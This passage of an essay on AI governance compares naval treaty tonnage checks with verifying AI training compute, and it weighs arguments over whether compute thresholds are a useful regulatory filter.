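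A ship was also in one piece, whereas a developer can divide a training run between data centres or pause it for months, and each part may look unremarkable. The legal total covers all the parts, so an inspector who sees only one cannot calculate it.

Outsiders hold better records of compute than they did of tonnage. A navy could build a ship in its own dockyard and keep the records of its weight to itself, whereas AI developers mostly buy specialised chips from a few suppliers, who know how many they sold. These sales records are better evidence of how much training a developer could have done than of what it actually trained.

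The naval powers had more time to check declared tonnage than anyone would have to check declared compute. *Bismarck* took four years to build, and foreign estimates of its weight took six to approach the true figure. The largest training runs take three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. The 1936 treaty's four-month notice period, which was short for a battleship, would be as long as the whole run. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a correct estimate that arrives two years late describes a model that is small by then. Data centres take longer to build than models take to train and are much easier to see, which is one reason to check them rather than the models.

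Finally, excess weight could slow a ship, submerge its armour or, if it lay too high up, capsize it. By contrast, using more compute than declared costs money but usually makes the model better, and no accident will reveal that the declared figure was wrong.

### Whether compute is worth checking

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were short-sighted, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute that year, but only as a first filter. Regulators could use it to choose which models to examine, then test those models to decide what safeguards they need.

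Events have supported Hooker's doubts about fixed numbers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any model Epoch knew of in mid-2026. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. If Anthropic's disclosure is right, most of its 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though its largest may still meet it.

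The argument for a filter still holds, because a filter only has to catch the models that need testing and can catch some others too. The EU's lower threshold probably still does that. But a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold as training became more efficient, and a lower threshold is harder to verify. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then in a little over two years about 1,000 H100s will be able to do in a month what takes 10,000 today. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for operations that use thousands of chips for several months.
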